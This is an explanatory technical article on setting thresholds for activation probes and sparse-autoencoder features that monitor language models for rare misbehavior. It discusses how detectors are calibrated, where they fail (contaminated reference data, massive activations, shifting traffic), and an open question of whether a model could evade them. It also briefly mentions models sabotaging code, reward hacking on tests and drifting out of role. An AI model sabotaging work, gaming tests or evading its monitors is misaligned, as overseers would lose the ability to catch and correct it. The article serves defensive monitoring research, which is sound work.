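# Estimating the Extreme Tails of Activation Distributions to Detect Rare AI Behavior

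## Activations, detector scores and thresholds

Large language models such as Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which turn input text into output text through a long series of arithmetic operations. The intermediate numbers they compute are called activations. An activation detector is a small program that reduces these numbers to a score and raises an alarm when the score is unusually high. Developers already use such detectors to catch people who misuse a model. Researchers hope to use them for the harder task of catching misbehavior by the model itself, such as sabotaging a task, deceiving a user, or responding to a backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone planted during training).

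Behavior of that kind may occur in one in a million conversations, or fewer. An alarm for it is useful only if ordinary conversations almost never set it off. The developer therefore has to use a limited sample of ordinary text to find a score that almost no ordinary text reaches. That score lies at the far end of the distribution, which statisticians call the tail. Estimating a point in the tail from limited data is an old problem, and its known methods and pitfalls also apply to activation detectors.

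### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the model's layers produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, each layer produces 10,000 vectors of 8,192 numbers.

One number out of the 8,192 seldom means much by itself. Many concepts do, however, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular set of weights on the 8,192 numbers. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, one multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

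s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the activation, w the weights and s the score. If the activation is (2, −1, 3) and the weights are (0.5, 1, 1), the score is (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (1 × 3) = 3.

A researcher can find a direction for a concept by collecting activations on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, then subtracting one average from the other. The texts can be very generic. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes detectors built from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes in one text and no in the other. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), researchers trained innocuous-looking changes to the input, called frames, to steer a model that takes images as well as text. They raised an alarm whenever the score along a frame's own direction left its usual range, allowing 5% false alarms. The alarm went off on 91–100% of 96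 new prompts when the frame was present, and on at most 7% when random noise of the same size replaced it.

Training sets the weights of a linear probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind does this. They run labeled texts through the model, save the activations from a middle layer, and adjust the weights and an added constant until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. A last step maps each score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which of two texts ranks as more suspicious.

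Sparse autoencoders supply directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and the amount of it in an activation, which is zero for most tokens, can serve as a score. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of language models, reported that classifiers using features can compete with probes on raw activations at spotting harmful prompts about bioweapons. But McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, cite later work that found features unreliable for monitoring, and use probes instead.

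All of these methods give one score per token. Classifying a whole conversation requires a rule for combining those scores, such as taking their average or maximum.

### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a decision only when someone picks a threshold. The detector fires when the score exceeds it. (Interpretability researchers also use the word more loosely, for any feature whose activation is above zero.) Suppose that a developer runs a detector on 1,000 benign transcripts and on 50 in which a model sabotages its task, with these results:

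| | Detector fires | Detector does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the fraction of benign cases on which the detector fires, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the fraction of sabotage cases on which it fires, here 30 in 50, or 60%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common sabotage is in the test. It is as high as 30 in 40 in the table only because the developer included so much sabotage.

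Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random target case scores above a random benign one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC can badly mislead when the behavior is rare. If every sabotage case scores above 92% of benign cases and below the remaining 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of benign cases exceed is above every sabotage case and detects none of them. Similarly, one of the monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 target cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates, so in *Cost-Effective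 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* they replaced it with a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives lower rates more weight.

One way for a developer to choose a threshold is to minimize expected cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for a sparse autoencoder feature that flags possible errors in a model's drafts. It assumes that a missed error costs $50, that a needless review costs $0.42 and that 2% of drafts contain an error, then tries different thresholds to find the one with the lowest expected cost. This method needs an error rate and a supply of errors to test on. For sabotage by a deployed model, nobody knows the rate and real examples are scarce.

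Benign text is plentiful, so a developer can decide how often the detector may fire on benign cases and use benign text alone to set the threshold that gives that rate. This threshold is a tail quantile of the benign scores. For example, the one-in-a-thousand quantile is the value exceeded by one in a thousand of all the scores benign text would produce. The exceedance probability of a threshold is the chance that a new benign score is above it, so at the true one-in-a-thousand quantile it is exactly 0.001. However, the developer has to estimate the quantile from a sample, and the estimate will be somewhat too high or too low. The actual exceedance probability might be 0.0007 or 0.0015, and the developer can't tell which from the sample alone.

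### Why rare behavior is hard to measure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model can therefore pass every test and still misbehave in deployment, even if the test queries perfectly resemble real ones.

The test sets used to evaluate activation probes are far smaller than the traffic that deployed models handle. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets of 86 to 2,984 cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used a main test set of 6,282 transcripts. Alphabet's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*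 (Rijo, 2026). If all of that traffic came in transcripts of 10,000 tokens, it would amount to about 3.2 million transcripts a minute, and a behavior that occurs in one transcript in a million would occur about three times a minute. The chance of seeing that behavior at least once in a random sample of 6,282 transcripts is about 0.6%.

Because real examples are scarce, researchers produce the behavior on purpose, using instructions, special training or simulated attacks. This gives them cases to count, but they don't know whether behavior that arises on its own would look the same inside the model.

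Benign data can also be too scarce to measure a very low false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues ran several monitors on 3,217 benign coding sessions, and some flagged none. The 95% interval for those monitors' false-positive rate still extended to 0.12%, or about one session in 830.

### Why developers want activation detectors

An alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read everything the first one reads and writes. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds little computation because it only takes a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes.

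McKenzie and colleagues quantified how much computation probes save. Their probes detect "high-stakes" interactions, meaning ones where the text indicates that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, using activations from the 31st layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with language models that classified interactions from the text. Their best probe design needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable as long as the monitored model is running anyway.

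On average across the test sets, the probes had an AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of mid-sized language models, while using about a millionth of the compute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They propose using the probe as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute. Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. For example, it classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A conversation can also be high-stakes without the model doing anything wrong, so these results are better evidence of how much compute probes save than of whether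 they can catch a model sabotaging its work.

The saving in a working system is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because hardware has to compute the scores in time. Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, built a somewhat larger probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters and measured its effect on a live server with 64 simultaneous users. Output fell by only 4.8% when the probe shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a similar figure, about 1% extra computation, for a complete system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and a stronger classifier examines what the probe flags. The company's previous system, which had no probe, added 23.7%. Google DeepMind has also put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

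Probes are also attractive because they can score each token as the model processes it, so an alarm can come before the output is complete. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded in getting harmful help from their model, and most of the detections came before the model began its answer. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, those attacks came from users, who had no chance to adapt to the probe. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether probes hold up against a model that is itself trying to avoid detection.

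### The running example and the four premises

Suppose a developer has trained a probe to detect sabotage by a model that writes software. Sabotage here means deliberately spoiling the work while appearing to do it, for instance by inserting a flaw into the code. The probe gives each token a score, and a higher score means more suspicious.

To set the threshold, the developer collects a reference sample of 10,000 benign scores, each from a different, unrelated transcript so that the scores are independent. Ten thousand tokens from a single transcript would contain much less information, since neighboring tokens share most of their context. The developer wants the probe to fire on one benign token in a thousand, so the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh largest scores. In use, the probe runs over transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, which is modest for this kind of work, since the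 median transcript in the test set of Alfano and colleagues had about 19,000 tokens.

The case for relying on such a detector has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Sabotage produces extreme scores. When the model sabotages its task, at least some tokens score higher than nearly all benign tokens do. No amount of benign data can establish this.
2. The reference sample is large enough to fix the threshold. From 10,000 scores, the developer can place it so that its exceedance probability is close to the intended one in a thousand.
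3. The threshold holds in use. Benign transcripts in deployment produce scores with much the same distribution as the reference sample, although users, tasks and the model itself keep changing.
4. People can act on the alarms. False alarms are few enough, and true ones a large enough share of the total, for someone to investigate them and step in before the damage is done.

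## Defining "firing" by a tail quantile

In symbols, a detector with threshold T fires on a token x when its score s(x) > T. Researchers choose T in at least five ways, and a statement such as "this feature fires on 0.1% of tokens" means something different under each. Three of them use a quantile. For a set of scores D and a fraction α, define

Q(α, D) = the smallest value t such that at most a fraction α of the scores in D exceed t

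In the running example, Q is the eleventh-largest of the 10,000 benign scores.

### Five rules for the threshold

The usual rule for sparse autoencoder features is T = 0, so a feature fires whenever its activation is above zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, uses this rule and calls a feature "dead" if it never fires. Features fire at very different rates under the zero rule. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a chest X-ray abnormality (a raised half of the diaphragm) that was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples.

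Defining firing as any activation above zero can also hide a threshold estimated from data. One type of sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens during training and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature fires on one text then depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this after training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) switches to a fixed cutoff, which is the smallest positive activation in each batch, averaged across batches, and sets everything below it to zero. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same method and reports cutoffs between 0.741 and 0.787, so any activation above zero in its autoencoders is at least 0.741.

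**A quantile of all activations: T = Q(α, all tokens).** An early example comes from networks that process images, where each unit produces a map of activations across the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave every unit k its own threshold Tₖ, such that

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

where aₖ is the unit's activation at any location in any image of a large labeled collection called Broden. They enlarged each map to the size of its image, marked the region where the unit fired, and compared it with the regions that people had labeled "horse", "lamp" and so on. If the overlap between the two regions was more than 4% of their combined area, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

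The choice of 0.5% affected which concepts were matched to units. According to the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a smaller fraction misses some objects, while a larger one matches units to generic concepts such as colors and textures. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was the color brown. Researchers have since applied similar quantiles to language models. For example, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of all activations to look for neurons that specialize in one language.

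**A quantile of benign activations: T = Q(α, benign tokens).** The running example uses this rule. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, also uses it for probes, with thresholds that allow false alarms on 1% or 2% of neutral turns. The benign data must not contain the target behavior, but unlabeled traffic from a deployed model might. If ten of the 10,000 reference scores came from unnoticed sabotage and were the highest in the sample, they would account for all the false alarms the threshold allows, and the probe would fire on none of the sample's benign tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which studies concepts in text and images, is stricter and draws negative tokens only from samples that don't contain the concept anywhere, because a model's attention can carry traces of a concept from one token to another.

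**The threshold T can be set at a quantile of activations on positive examples, T = Q(δ, positive tokens).** The researcher chooses what fraction δ of the tokens that show the concept should fire. This fixes the detection rate per token but not the false-positive rate. Goldberg and colleagues use this definition to study how much of the useful signal is in the highest scores.

**A threshold tuned on labels: T = the t that maximizes F1(t).** F1 is a common measure of accuracy that penalizes both kinds of error:

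F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of target tokens that fire, FP the number of benign tokens that fire, and FN the number of target tokens that don't. Goldberg and colleagues also apply this rule to whole samples for their main concept detector.

### The rules disagree

Suppose that a feature gives the following scores to 20 tokens, five of which come from sabotage:

| Type of token | Scores |
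|---|---|
| Sabotage | 9, 7, 6, 4, 1 |
| Benign | 8, 5, 3, 2, and eleven zeros |

With α and δ both at 20%, a fraction large enough to work on such a small set, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Scores that fire | Sabotage tokens caught | Benign tokens that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 0 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 15 |
| Top 20% of all tokens | 5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
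| Top 20% of benign tokens | 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Top 20% of sabotage tokens | 7 | 9, 8 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| Highest F1 | 3 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 15 |

Each rule picks a different set of tokens. The three quantile rules have thresholds of 5, 2 and 7 because each takes 20% of a different population.

Making sabotage rarer can also change the threshold that maximizes F1, but it doesn't change the benign quantile. If the set held twenty copies of every benign token, the highest F1 would be only 0.33, at a threshold of 8, where only the top sabotage token fires. The benign quantile would stay at 2, since copying every benign token equally doesn't change the fraction above any value. A developer who tunes F1 on a test set full of sabotage is therefore choosing a threshold suited to conditions where sabotage is common.

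The choice of rule matters on real models too. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) used two methods to look for neurons that specialize in a language. One method counts activations above zero, and the other counts those above the 90th percentile. The two methods picked largely different neurons.

### What a quantile rule fixes and what it leaves open

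A quantile rule fixes the firing rate on the reference sample and makes the scale of the scores irrelevant. Doubling every score, or squeezing all of them into the range from 0 to 1 without creating ties, leaves the same tokens above the threshold. This helps when comparing units whose activations differ greatly in size, as Bau and colleagues needed to do.

A quantile threshold fixes the firing rate in advance, so the rate is no evidence that the feature means anything. A direction made of random weights will also fire on 0.1% of tokens if someone sets its threshold at its own top-0.1% quantile. The formula that Mondal and colleagues print for a neuron's relevance to a language has the same problem if taken literally. It computes the fraction of the neuron's activations in that language that are above the 90th percentile of those same activations. This is 10% for every neuron, apart from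 ties, so it can't be used to rank neurons. However, their text also refers to the "overall activation distribution", and a percentile from a wider pool of activations would avoid the problem.

For the same reason, a rule based on a quantile of all tokens fires even when the concept is absent. Without the five sabotage tokens in the invented set, the top-20% rule's threshold drops from 5 to 2, and the rule fires on the benign tokens that score 8, 5 and 3. In a corpus of a million tokens without any sabotage, a top-0.1% rule will still fire on about 1,000 tokens. A researcher who reads those tokens may well see a pattern, even though none of them involve sabotage.

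Evidence that a unit's firing means something has to come from labels or another outside check. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of one layer in an image network, which replaced its 256 units with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures carry exactly the same information, and each gets its own threshold by the same 0.5% rule, but the number of distinct concepts the layer detected fell by 80%. The firing rule did not change, so the difference came entirely from comparing the firings with the labels.

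Labels on the firing examples alone aren't enough either. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals. If a researcher looks only at pictures on which it fires, "animal" fits them all and scores as well as the correct description, "pet". Ruling out "animal" requires pictures of animals on which the neuron doesn't fire, such as bears and flamingos. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably distinguished a correct description from ones that were too broad or too narrow.

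Setting the threshold at a quantile of benign scores also doesn't determine the detection rate. One probe in *AgentDecept*, for falsification by the agent, has an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the target transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. No one could have predicted the size of that drop from the benign scores alone.

### A quantile depends on its reference population

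Activation capping is a recent method that uses a percentile to change a model's behavior instead of raising an alarm. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced it to stop chatbots from drifting out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. The researchers found a direction v that separates a model's ordinary responses from those it gives while playing other characters. Higher scores along v are more assistant-like. When the score of an activation h falls below a limit τ, the method raises it to τ:

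h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the score, and we take v to have length 1. If the score is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the score becomes 5. If the score is already above 5, nothing changes.

To set τ, the researchers computed scores for 912,000 responses, some from the ordinary assistant and some from the model in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and chose the 25th because it gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities. The average score of an ordinary assistant response was also near the 25th percentile. With this limit, the rate of harmful responses to prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character fell by nearly 60%, without a loss of performance on four capability tests. The 25th percentile is far from the tail, since a quarter of the reference responses fall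 below it. Acting that often is acceptable for a mild correction but too frequent for an alarm that calls for an investigation.

The limit came from English text, and it doesn't carry over to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the average score of Qwen3-32B's ordinary responses in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the limit. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's typical behavior, and by more in languages that are rarer on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to calibrate the limit separately for each language. A typical Swahili response can rank near the bottom of the English scores without anything being wrong.

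Moving to a new kind of task raises the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used an upper cap to discourage a model from cheating on programming tests. They used labels to choose a threshold that separated cheating from other reasoning. The scores were distributed differently on ordinary-language tasks, and they set aside 91 of their 400 new examples to choose new thresholds. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a limit halfway between the tails of two reference distributions, one from text in which a model describes a concept and one from text in which it acts the concept out.

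A new corpus can change what the top-scoring sentences appear to have in common, as well as how high they score. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that in BERT, an older language model, a neuron's highest-scoring sentences often share a clear pattern within one dataset but a different pattern in another. One neuron's apparent link with song titles disappeared when the researchers switched to 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. They recommend interpreting neurons with several datasets.

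### Duplicates, padding and ties

Duplicates in the reference sample can also distort the threshold. Suppose the dataset contains eleven copies of one transcript, and its highest-scoring token enters the reference sample eleven times. If no other score is as high, the eleven largest scores are equal. The threshold is the eleventh-largest score, so it equals the sample maximum, and the probe fires on nothing in the sample. Removing duplicates fixes this, but it isn't always right. If users send the same template thousands of times a day, its copies belong in a sample meant to represent their traffic.

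Padding has the opposite effect. Software that processes several texts at once often pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If half of the 10,000 reference scores came from padding and were all low, the ten scores above the threshold would all come from the 5,000 real tokens. The probe would then fire on 0.2% of real tokens, twice the intended rate.

The developer should also exclude the first token of each transcript, both when setting the threshold and when running the probe, because many language models produce unusually large activations on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In transcripts of 1,000 tokens, first tokens make up exactly 0.1% of the total, so if they also have the highest scores, a top-0.1% rule fires only on them. Excluding them only from the reference sample would make the probe fire at the start of every transcript.

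When scores can tie, it matters whether firing means s > T or s ≥ T. Without ties, the two definitions differ by at most one token in the sample. The X-ray feature is active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, fewer than the 500 that make up the top 0.1%, so its top-0.1% quantile is exactly zero. With s > T it fires on those 159 samples, or 0.03%, but with s ≥ T it fires on all 500,000. Using s > T is safer because a feature then never fires on more than the intended fraction of the reference sample, though it may fire on much less.

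Published methods differ on whether a value equal to the threshold counts as firing. Goldberg and colleagues use ≥. Bau and colleagues define the threshold with > but mark image regions with ≥. For a unit that is never negative and is positive at fewer than 0.5% of locations, their formula as printed would mark every pixel of every image. They also compute the threshold from the small activation maps and apply it to the enlarged ones, so the fraction of pixels that fire may not be 0.5% even without ties.

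Probes whose scores run from 0 to 1 can also produce ties at the top of that range. Hardware often stores numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so scores above roughly 0.998 round to exactly 1. If more than one benign token in a thousand scores that high, the threshold is 1 and the probe can never fire. Setting the threshold on the raw score, before the probe maps it into that range, avoids this problem.

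## What the tail of an activation distribution contains

A threshold set at the score that only one in a thousand benign inputs exceed catches sabotage only if sabotage scores above it. Whether it does depends on how high the benign scores reach, since this sets the threshold, and on which inputs score highest.

### The shapes of benign scores

Scores along a concept direction often follow a roughly normal (Gaussian) distribution. Goldberg and colleagues found this shape, centered at zero, at each layer when they plotted the scores of tokens from samples that lack a given concept. This is expected because a score adds up thousands of weighted activations, and sums of many loosely related terms tend toward a normal distribution.

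Activations of single units in image networks are distributed differently. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin measured activations in three convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, on four collections of images. The earliest layers showed traces of a bell curve that came from the colors of the input. From the third layer on, the bell curve was gone, and most values were small while a few were very large. The tail grew longer with depth, although on the two easier collections it shortened sharply in the last layer.

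Kurtosis is a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are:

K = E[(X − μ)⁴] / (E[(X − μ)²])²

Here X is the score, μ is its mean, and E stands for an average. The fourth power gives most of the weight to scores far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give a higher kurtosis.

But kurtosis doesn't determine where a tail quantile lies. The table compares four distributions, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Student's t, here with 5 degrees of freedom, is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

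| Distribution | Kurtosis | Value exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | Value exceeded by 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 3 | 3.09 | 4.75 |
| Exponential | 9 | 5.91 | 12.8 |
| Student's t | 9 | 4.57 | 19.2 |

The exponential and Student's t distributions have the same kurtosis, but the exponential has the higher quantile at one in a thousand and the lower one at one in a million. Suppose a developer wants to cut false alarms from one in a thousand to one in a million. The threshold barely moves if the scores are uniform, because they have an upper limit. It rises by 1.7 if the scores are normal and by 6.9 if they are exponential, and it more than quadruples if they follow Student's t. Extreme value theory describes this difference with a single number, the shape parameter.

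A histogram that looks normal is therefore weak evidence about the tail. In the running example, only ten of the 10,000 benign scores lie above the threshold, too few to see in a plot of the whole sample.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In language models, outlier dimensions are coordinates of the activation vector that are large at every token. Massive activations are even larger but occur at very few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position, and nearly the same for every input.

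In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. They counted an activation as massive if its size was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. Twenty of the models had at least one. The largest activation in each model ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in a version of Gemma 3.

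These values lie far above the rest of the distribution instead of forming the thin end of a smooth tail. In a representative layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the five largest activations were all 13,248 and the hundredth largest was 12,224, while the top 1% began at only 3.94. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement in four models on random subsets of 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of the maximum was at most about 10% of its average, so the peaks weren't due to a few odd texts.

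Researchers disagree about whether models need these activations. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, blame the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Their small models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with the popular optimizer Adam, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. By changing both the optimizer and the attention formula, they cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the massive activations reappeared inside it. The two results are compatible, since one study changed the training algorithm and the other changed the architecture. Either way, developers who monitor existing models have to deal with the outliers those models already have.

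Kaul and colleagues report kurtosis across the coordinates of one token's vector, but a detector's threshold depends on how one score varies from token to token. A coordinate that equals 1,000 at every token shifts every score and the threshold by the same amount, so it does not change which tokens exceed the threshold. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines outlier dimensions as those whose average is large compared with their variation between tokens. Such dimensions can leave many of an autoencoder's features permanently at zero, and subtracting the average activation before training fixes this.

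Subtracting an average doesn't help when a coordinate is huge at only a few tokens. In a direction of length 1 with random weights on 8,192 coordinates, a typical weight is about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, so an activation of 1,000 changes the score by about 11. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, that token lies about 11 standard deviations from the rest, whatever the text is about. The developer should therefore exclude the first token of each transcript. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token with the massive activation has very consistent properties across inputs, so a developer can identify the positions to exclude in advance.

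### Mixtures of contexts

Benign traffic also mixes code, prose, tables and many languages, and each can have its own distribution of scores. Suppose that nearly all benign tokens have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one token in 2,000 comes from blocks of encoded data, where scores center on 50 with the same standard deviation. The one-in-a-thousand quantile is then 3.3, and half of the false alarms at that threshold come from encoded data. The one-in-ten-thousand quantile is 50.8.

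If users start pasting four times as much encoded data, so that it makes up one token in 500, the one-in-a-thousand quantile rises from 3.3 to 50. A sabotage token with a score of 10 would be above the old threshold and far below the new one. A histogram of the scores would look much the same in both cases, with a bell curve around zero and a barely visible bump far to the right.

If the developer knows which contexts matter, one remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. Another is to retrain the probe with encoded data among its benign examples, so that it stops giving such data high scores.

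### Whether concepts show up in the tail

The first premise behind a tail-based detector is that sabotage produces extreme scores. Researchers have found something similar for ordinary concepts. When Chapman and Farvardin removed the largest activations from an image network, its accuracy collapsed, while removing the smallest ones did little harm. In that network, the tail held the information needed to recognize everyday objects.

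Goldberg and colleagues studied the question in three transformers, the type of network behind today's language models: CLIP, which matches images with captions; Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which takes images and text; and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which turns text into vectors. Their image datasets label which parts of a picture show a dog, a train or leather. Their text datasets label counterclaims in student essays, topics in reviews of an Apple operating system, and emotions in Reddit comments. They found a direction for each concept and scored every token along it.

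Most tokens that showed a concept did not have unusually high scores. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labeled materials, the share of concept tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept rose with depth but peaked at an average of only about 40%. Most images containing a concept had at least one of these high-scoring tokens, which the researchers call SuperActivators. But an image without the concept could easily have a token above that percentile too, since 2% of the tokens from such images do by definition. If the scores were independent, an image with 100 such tokens would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

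#### How attention stretches the tail

The study's explanation for the tail involves attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from others. A model has many attention heads, which do this in parallel. Goldberg and colleagues analyze an idealized head that responds only to the concept direction and writes its output along the same direction. Token i, with score sᵢ, gets a new score

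sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

The attention weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), and the weights for each token add up to 1. The positive constants λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes the concept and how strongly the concept affects the head's attention. A high-scoring token puts more attention weight on other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. A token that scores 0 attends to all ten equally and gains their average score, 0.30. The token that scores 1 gains 0.57, and the one that scores 2 gains 0.97. The new scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The step widens the gap between the lower two scores from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the upper two from 1 to 1.39.

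Two theorems generalize this. According to one, the gap Δ between any two unequal scores grows at each step:

Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ

V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the range between the two tokens. It is always positive, so every gap widens. The other theorem is that if the attention-weighted scores are skewed, with a longer tail toward high values, the rate of growth increases with the score, so gaps near the top grow faster than gaps in the middle.

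This growth can't continue indefinitely. After enough steps, each token's attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, so all high-scoring tokens gain nearly the same amount and the ratios between their scores approach 1. The researchers argue that real models don't reach that point because they have too few layers and too much interference from their other parts. That interference also weakens the basic result, because only gaps that are large relative to it are sure to grow.

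Goldberg and colleagues checked whether real models work this way by looking for heads that fit the description. They found at least one for every concept in every model, with a median of six. Then they switched heads off and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, the gap shrank more when they switched off the best-fitting heads first than when they switched heads off in random order.

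The theorems describe how a model amplifies an existing skew, but they don't explain where the skew comes from. They also assume that the model has a head devoted to the concept. Goldberg and colleagues did not look for heads devoted to sabotage or deception, and a model might lack one for a behavior that was rare in its training. The equations also apply whether a high score is correct or mistaken. If a harmless token starts with a high score along the direction, the same process can raise it further, which would lengthen the benign tail as well.

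#### Detection results

To turn this into a detector, the researchers classified each sample by its single highest-scoring token and compared the result with other methods. These included averaging the scores, using the last token, using a summary vector for the whole sample, and simply asking the model whether the concept was present. For Llama, with directions trained as linear probes, the F1 scores were:

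| Dataset | Highest-scoring token | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.83 | 0.69, asking the model |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51, average score |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.82 | 0.71, average score |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.64 | 0.55, summary vector |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.58, summary vector |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.45 | 0.35, summary vector |

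Across all models and ways of finding a direction, the highest-scoring token did best in 47 of 48 comparisons on these six datasets. On a dataset of sarcastic posts, it did best in only one of eight. The researchers suspect that the way they generated part of that dataset caused this.

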